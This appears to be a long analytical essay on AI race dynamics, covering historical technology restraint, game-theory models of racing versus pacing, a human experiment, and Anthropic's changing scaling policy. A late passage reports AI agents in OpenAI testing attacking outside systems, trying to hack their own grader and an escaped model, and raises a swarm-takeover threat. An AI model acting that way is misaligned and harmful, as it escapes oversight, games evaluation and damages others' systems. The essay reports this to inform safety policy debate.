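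Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of refusal, but many still need investigation, and some may turn out not to be refusals. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view of gasoline cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time also performed poorly. Gasoline cars were the better product for drivers who wanted to travel further.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a situation in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but holds back because it would harm others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases.

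- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists discouraged even small experiments, and opponents could then object that nobody had shown it to be safe.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised construction costs about tenfold. With fewer plants to build, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.
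- **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.** Such trials might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month. Regulators and ethics boards take the blame when a trial goes wrong but get little credit when it saves lives, so they tend to refuse.

The main doubt about all three cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether those who held back would have received much of the benefit. A vaccine maker that finished a month early would have saved many lives but might not have earned much more. Abstaining also didn't let a rival take the abstainer's place. A country without reactors may pay more for electricity, but it does not lose its territory to a neighbor that has them. These cases refute the claim that people always adopt useful technology, but they are much weaker evidence about technology that rivals can use against those who refuse it.

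Nuclear weapons are better evidence on that point, because a rival's bomb is a serious threat and most states that considered building their own still stopped. Some of them could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, which made stopping less dangerous.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan would be the most striking case if the usual story were true. According to Kirkus Reviews, Noel Perrin argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese, whose weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's in 1575, gave up firearms for more than 200 years after 1637. Maas's list includes a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers at the time.

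*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. The 1588 order to disarm villagers mentioned guns, but officials mainly enforced it against the carrying of swords, which marked a warrior's rank. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while warriors had 200. Villagers used their guns largely to hunt and to drive animals off their crops.

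Japan stopped using guns in war mostly because its wars ended. lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes the argument that once the regional lords could not obtain firearms, the Tokugawa government had no need to make them either. Victory had given one ruler the power to end the competition. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979) doubted that a closed feudal country in a long peace could prove that technology is controllable. Japan is better evidence that an arms race can fade once the rivalry ends than that rivals can give up a weapon while still fighting.

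### The races that never began

Historical examples are a poor guide to how often restraint succeeds, because weapons that were rejected are harder to find in the record than weapons that armies used. A committee's decision against a weapon may survive only as a memo in a closed archive. Maas adds that later writers tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they mistake a decision to hold back for a technical failure.

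The muskets, battleships, trading computers and social media described above are all cases where restraint failed or has yet to succeed, so they can show how a treadmill works but not how common treadmills are. Suppose 100 rivalries could have become technology races, and half did. If historians record 90% of the races and 10% of the cases of restraint, their books will contain 45 races and 5 cases of restraint. A reader would conclude that rivals race 90% of the time instead of 50%.

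Older evidence can disappear. *No True Scotland*, an essay from Maas's newsletter criticalmaas, mentions wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that stood at least 400 feet tall in the second century and burned down completely. Maas argues that researchers should therefore consider premodern societies as evidence about technological choices instead of dismissing them in advance. That would correct one bias, but a researcher who looks for restraint can introduce another. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists chlorofluorocarbons and airships among its uninvestigated candidates. Chlorofluorocarbons worked well and damaged the ozone layer, while airships may just have lost to airplanes. The length of such a list is little evidence of restraint until someone checks each case.

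### What separates the failures from the refusals

The clearest difference is how much others' adoption harms someone who holds back alone. Members of tribes without muskets could be killed by tribes that had them, and a student without Instagram loses touch with friends who still use it. But Italy mainly lost the benefits of nuclear reactors by going without them. Refusal is easier when this harm is small, meaning the second condition for a treadmill is weak or absent.

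Competitors are also easier to restrain when someone has power over all of them and little stake in the technology. Ethics boards could block vaccine trials because they earned nothing from faster vaccines. No such body had power over the Māori tribes, or over Britain and Germany. In financial markets, exchanges and regulators have the power to act, but exchanges profit from speed and regulators have not agreed on a remedy. Authority is therefore not enough if those who hold it gain from the contest or doubt that it does harm.

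Maas finds unilateral restraint more likely when a technology takes a long time to develop, has an uncertain payoff, and has no profitable uses along the way. Geoengineering is still at that stage, while a musket was useful as soon as its owner had powder and shot. But early restraint can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

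Maas considered these helpful features weak or absent in AI, which is profitable at every stage of its development. AI Impacts likewise expected AI developers to capture more of the value they create than reactor builders could. It also warned that inspectors might struggle to tell a data center training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. Norms among researchers may now be stronger than when those assessments appeared in 2022 and 2023, since many employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. But the geoengineering taboo worked by keeping scientists out of a small field, and a great many people have already built careers in AI.

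## When would self-interested rivals choose to slow down?

Self-interested rivals would slow down if continuing at full speed were dangerous enough to threaten their own profits, and if each could see the other slowing too. Economists have recently tried to work out how great the danger would have to be. Their answers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about whether one company's caution changes what its rivals do.

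*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger can rise when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about one another. But each team in the model chooses its level of caution only once, so none can slow down in the hope that the others will follow.

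### Does racing always pay?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers are trapped. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. Several independent parties each make their own choice.
2. Each can hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
4. All of them would be better off if all held back.
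5. Nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.

Dasdan proves that if all five hold, the only equilibrium is for everyone to seek an advantage. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no one to enforce cooperation. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by punishing anyone who stops cooperating. Dasdan replies that this works only if the players are patient, the game has no end and everyone can see what the others do. He thinks AI development doesn't meet these conditions.

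The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the third condition, which is the one in dispute. Dasdan's main evidence that competition overwhelms restraint is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But a drone mainly harms the enemy, while an AI disaster could also ruin the company that caused it.

The bank run, one of Dasdan's own examples, does not meet the third condition. A depositor gains by withdrawing only if others are likely to withdraw, and can otherwise safely leave the money in the bank. A bank therefore has two stable outcomes, calm and panic, and which one occurs depends on what depositors expect one another to do.

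AI companies may be in a similar position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

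### A model in which pacing can pay

In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit.

Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and sets a safety threshold. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may rise the further the firm is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

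Three more numbers describe the firms' incentives:

- **α** is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- **β** is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.
- ***r*** is the discount rate, which measures how much less the firm values future profits than present ones.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the same is true of AI developers. In the model, the firms' shared interest in slowing down therefore comes entirely from the risk of disaster.

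Suppose, for illustration, that *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *r* = 0.3. A firm that races for a year while its rival pauses raises its own profit by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 26%. If both race, each firm's profit grows by about 22%.

### How much risk would make firms slow down?

The simplest case is one in which the yearly risk of disaster, λ, is the same at any distance above the threshold. Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold. They can pace together forever at speed *g*, which carries no risk, or race together forever. The value of each choice, in years of starting profit, is

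pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)) = 1 / (0.1 + λ).

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the risk of losing everything works like a higher discount rate. Pacing pays at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10% a year.

The discount rate cancels out, so in this case patience makes no difference.

Two firms that cared only about profit would prefer to race at any risk of disaster below ten percent a year. That threshold is very high, since at that rate the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 63%. The firms would therefore race at many levels of risk that the public would find intolerable.

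This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but they might not reach it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for equilibria in which each firm's plan is the best reply to the other's and depends only on the current state of capabilities and safety. They compared a plan of always racing with a pacing plan, described below, and found three regions.

| Yearly risk | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
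|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 10% | Only racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 10% to 25% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 25% | Only pacing |

If the risk rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this constant risk the effective hazard.

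The lower cutoff equals the risk at which the firms start to prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Below that risk, either firm will break away, because a firm that races while the other paces does at least as well as it would if both raced. Above it, each firm can deter the other by threatening to race after any breach.

The upper cutoff depends on what a firm would do if its rival raced regardless. If the rival matches a slowdown, the firm loses some growth from its own progress but regains part of it because the rival does less damage, so the net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 10 percentage points of growth a year. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses the full (1 − *g*)α, or 25 points. A firm in the lead will slow down alone only if doing so removes more than 25 points of yearly risk.

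Between the cutoffs, the firms can be stuck racing. At a yearly risk of 20%, joint pacing is worth 5 years of profit and joint racing only 3.3, but a firm that expects its rival to race will still race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, but a firm that cares only about profit will avoid even that small loss. In this region, a credible signal that a rival will slow down could change the outcome even if the payoffs stayed the same.

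Stronger rivalry widens this middle region. If β rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while α stays at 0.5, the lower cutoff falls to 5% and the upper one stays at 25%. The firms have more to gain from a joint slowdown, but neither finds it easier to slow down alone.

The model also casts doubt on Dasdan's conclusion. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so his fourth condition fails. Above it, they can sustain pacing. So when firms choose between permanent racing and permanent pacing, and each can see what the other is doing, the tragedy he describes, in which everyone prefers restraint but only racing is stable, does not arise.

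### What pacing asks of the leader

Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader chooses when to stop and wait, and once the two firms are level, they advance together safely. The leader must therefore be willing to give up its lead, which would be hard for American developers who see staying ahead of China as a safety measure in itself.

Pacing also gets harder after the firms have raced too far. If both are above the threshold and pause, the risk continues until safety catches up, and meanwhile their profits stop growing. In the example, at a yearly risk of 20%, a joint pause is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. Because safety advances at half the racing speed, catching up would take longer than that once the firms had raced beyond the threshold for about 1.6 years. Both would then earn more by racing on, even though they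 would have earned more still by pacing from the start.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms have less growth to give up. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall by half, to 5% and 12.5%. But Fudenberg and Koh found that when risk grows steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

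In the theoretical model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In reality, companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a permanent lead, because both firms then advance at the same speed.

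In the example, secret racing for a year creates a lead of half a unit, which raises the cheat's profit by about 28% compared with being level. The longest lag at which pacing still holds depends on the risk:

| Yearly risk | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the risk is only slightly above the lower cutoff. At a risk of 11%, a six-month lag would be enough to make joint pacing collapse. A developer that wanted its rivals to slow down could therefore gain by revealing its internal progress, perhaps by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

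The lag version assumes that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's escaped model, which the company had not released, suggests that a model can be dangerous before then. If secret models are dangerous, a cheat faces the danger before it earns the profit, so cheating is less attractive than in the table. But secret models can also speed up research, which would increase the cheat's lead.

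Transparency can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. In that case, faster news of a rival's stop makes it more attractive for each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so a modest gain in transparency can make an early stop less likely. A larger gain makes an early stop possible again, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and follow quickly.

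This result holds partly because stopping is permanent. A company that could restart would lose less by stopping first, so it should be less tempted to wait.

### Counting harm to the public

The firms in these models fear a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. The worked example shows roughly how much of those losses they would have to count.

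Suppose a firm treats a disaster as costing it *K* years of its starting profit, on top of the profits it would lose. Racing then has an expected present cost of λ*K* / (*r* + λ). Without this cost, joint racing at a yearly risk of 5% is worth 6.7 years of profit, compared with 5 for joint pacing. With it, pacing becomes the better choice once *K* reaches about 12. At a yearly risk of 1%, *K* would have to reach about 127.

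A company earning $10 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annualized adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, would earn about $1.3 trillion in 127 years. If a disaster cost the world $100 trillion, the company would need to count little more than 1% of the damage as its own loss to prefer joint pacing at a risk of 1% a year. Even weak concern for the public could therefore matter more than the fear of lost profit.

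But a company that counts harm to the public may also count AI's benefits. Altman and Amodei both believe these will be large, and a developer that expects AI to cure diseases could see delay as harmful to the public as well as to itself. Counting everyone's interests favors slowing down only if the harm avoided outweighs the benefits delayed.

### More than two firms

In most models, restraint becomes harder as the number of firms grows. With only two, each knows whose response matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies companies competing through a "takeoff period," which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable.

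| Companies and rule | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose other values to fit them. The table therefore illustrates how competition works in the model and is not a forecast.

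Gan explains the gap by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total risk (strictly, the cumulative hazard) before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the month must cut that risk by about 0.25 percentage points. A company racing against two others requires a cut of 8.3 points. Most of the difference arises because a company that delays alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the commercial prize. The rest arises because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds for all of them.

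Extra safety work only partly solves this problem. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing harder.

Sharing research has a larger effect in the model. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In treadmill terms, the innovator's profit would disappear at once, so companies would lose their reason to hurry. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read what they published.

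In Gan's model, each company chooses a fixed share of compute and keeps to it, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Those responses sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's results therefore apply better to companies that ignore one another's moves than to a handful of developers that watch each other closely. *Racing to Ruin* includes an argument that any number of firms could stop together if each saw every stop immediately and knew the others were rational. But this would require every firm to trust all the others, and one reckless firm could undo it.

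Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the paper's model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed. A merger could therefore reduce the risk, though it would leave customers with fewer suppliers.

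### Disagreement about the risk

Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't need to know when a disaster will strike, but they must agree on the odds and on where the safety threshold lies. Real developers have no way to measure either. Suppose one firm puts the yearly risk at 15% and the other at 5%. In the worked example, the first would prefer to pace together, but the second would prefer to race and would break away. Because the danger depends on the more capable firm, the less worried firm would set the risk for both.

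The chance that at least one firm is overconfident grows with the number of firms. Better evidence about risk could therefore help even if it didn't change the average estimate. If it brought the two firms' estimates together at 12%, both would be inside the range where pacing can last.

Firms also have a motive to believe that the risk is low, since that belief lets them keep racing with a clear conscience.

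### When one winner takes everything

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of shared ruin gives firms a reason to slow down, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such a risk can fail to deter anyone. Tan studies a race in which the first to deploy AGI gains a decisive advantage and the second gets almost nothing.

In a simplified model, deploying AGI causes a disaster with probability *p*, in which case every player loses *D*, and otherwise gives the winner a prize *W*. A player that deploys first expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −*pD*. Deploying first is therefore better by (1 − *p*)*W*, however large *D* is, because the player faces the same risk of disaster either way.

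If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the player would give up the prize but avoid the disaster, and a large enough *D* would make waiting the better choice. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down at any time and respond to each other.

Tan's model fits a race with a finish line. The AI market of 2026 is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms earn a steady flow of profits. If recursive self-improvement turned that market into a race with a finish line, warnings about the size of the disaster would do little to slow anyone.

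Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize or making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers because the same failures could also cause smaller disasters that a court could punish.

### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and usually paid more.

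The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. A person's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

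The prize may explain much of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback and gave an expected total of about 99 points, compared with 59 if both played Safe throughout. The maximum risk therefore did little to discourage a small number of Unsafe choices.

A rival's behavior mattered more. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. The effect was weaker in an analysis that accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that analysis, if the player had chosen Safe in the previous round, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds by about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual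 threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The idea is plausible, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival states, also predicts that a frontrunner's lead allows it to pause while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. In the experiment's most detailed analysis, each step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. The effect barely reached statistical significance and did not appear in the simpler analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

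One player's recklessness also could not cause a setback for the other in the experiment, so we can't tell from it whether fear of a common disaster would make rivals cooperate. But players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so, and rivals who copy each other in this way could keep each other slow as well as fast.

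## What has happened when AI developers tried to slow down?

AI developers have so far slowed down for weeks at a time, and they have made any longer slowdown depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic, which has the fullest record, promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, withdrew that promise in February 2026, and delayed some of its work that November.

### The promise to pause

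Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its core was a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models until they were.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. At first, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

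Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and later judged their cost reasonable. The next level of safeguards looked much harder to achieve, and Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It explained that its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and stronger models appeared before the slower laboratory trials ended. Anthropic also said that politicians had shifted their attention from safety rules to competitiveness, and that the next level might require defenses against the most capable government hackers, which the research organization RAND considered currently impossible.

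Anthropic mainly cited a collective action problem to justify giving up the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore acted on an expectation that pausing would put it at a competitive disadvantage, before any pause had tested that expectation.

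The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund accept this argument and prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they point out that a real pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, which a written risk report is not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a signal can move rivals from racing to pacing.

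### Commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix to the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, described below.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
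| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that most resembles a treadmill, in which several developers are about level and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. Like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, Anthropic has committed to waiting when it is ahead, but it has committed to a safe speed afterward only if every serious competitor is careful too.

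If two developers each promised to match the other's safety, they could keep their promises by both being careful or by both being careless. Anthropic hopes companies can make the careful outcome more likely by showing one another what they are doing. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar allowances in the safety frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations to the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

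These clauses differ mainly in each company's starting standard. Like Anthropic before 2026, OpenAI started with a high standard that it could lower if a rival behaved badly. Anthropic now starts with a lower standard that it can raise if rivals behave well. OpenAI's version protects the public better when evidence about rivals is poor, because the company must confirm a rival's misconduct before relaxing its own standard. Google DeepMind attached fewer conditions, which made its commitment the easiest to set aside.

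### Calls for a slowdown

In early June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, published a post by Marina Favaro, the company's head of policy, and Jack Clark, one of its founders. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. The financial journalist 杨 reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发* that they compared the task to negotiating nuclear arms treaties but thought AI would be harder to check, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. They also warned that a developer that kept going while others paused might take the lead.

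The timing made people suspicious. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing." The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) added that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic, because billions of dollars in revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. Anthropic was doing well against OpenAI at the time, so a freeze in June would have kept it ahead, much as Churchill's battleship holiday would have kept Britain ahead of Germany.

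The employees' statement on pacing followed in July. According to a report listed by The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed that letter after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. The two positions are hard to combine, because a developer can't easily withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

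OpenAI's August pause came after AI agents it was testing attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which took customers from Anthropic. A leading developer could therefore lose two weeks of training and still be ahead of its closest rival a few weeks later. But OpenAI had probably done most of the work on Astra before the pause, so the pause could still have set the company back.

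In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in OpenAI's incident had worked together with fanatical devotion, even trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

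The only step he proposed that Anthropic took on by itself was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The slowdown would need the cooperation of rivals and governments. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, publicly agreed with him, but this did not commit either man's company to a slower pace.

A week later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). A Chinese account of the same story, IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, that put Astra at about 13% of businesses' AI spending and Anthropic's Claude Fable at about 8%. Anthropic's managers were also assessing the new model's safety and debating whether to spend money on it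 or focus on becoming more profitable.

OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to different companies' models, recorded a larger shift. The journalist 潘 reported in *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战* that Anthropic's share of use was above 50% from January to June but fell to about 35% in the first week of September, while OpenAI's rose to about 65%. These shares add up to 100%, so they presumably cover only the two companies. They also include days when many developers were trying Astra for the first time. The Ramp figure for Fable understates Anthropic's position because many customers preferred its cheaper Opus 5. Still, investors were reconsidering Anthropic's place in the market just as its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

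Anthropic kept releasing models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and, in early November, Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development by itself. It would admit the evaluators, but it wanted every other measure to apply across the industry. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, and a promise to give up revenue might put them off. Five weeks after filing it, Anthropic delayed training without waiting for its rivals, so either the company changed its mind or its plans depended less on the rest of the industry than they had seemed to.

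EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported on an October 19 roadmap in which Anthropic wrote that rules against releasing dangerous models might not be enough without measures on the speed of research.

On November 5, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A doubling is part of the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that plausibly owes much to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. A doubled pace means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. If an ordinary year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

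The evaluation group METR checked Anthropic's own assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the call was close. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

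On November 9, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not itself meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. The next day, it told investors in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Before 2026, the policy would have required Anthropic to have much stronger safeguards ready or pause after crossing a comparable threshold, unless a careless rival had triggered the exception. The current policy probably requires no delay, because Anthropic must delay by itself only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and in September OpenAI matched Anthropic's best model within days.

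The episode somewhat supports the argument that the old promise discouraged candor, because Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer risked a halt. But the declaration was easy to miss. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Competition also limited what outsiders could learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." A developer that wants rivals to trust its restraint has to show them how fast it is moving, but the same details could help them move faster. Inspectors who see everything but publish only a conclusion can partly solve this problem if rivals trust the inspectors.

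### How much did the November delays slow AI?

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

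The AI Futures Project estimated how far each of the first two measures would push back particular milestones, using a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of the work. Its forecasters are uncertain about the inputs and get a wide range of results, so they report the median. Lifland's median estimate is that the training delay would push milestones back by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

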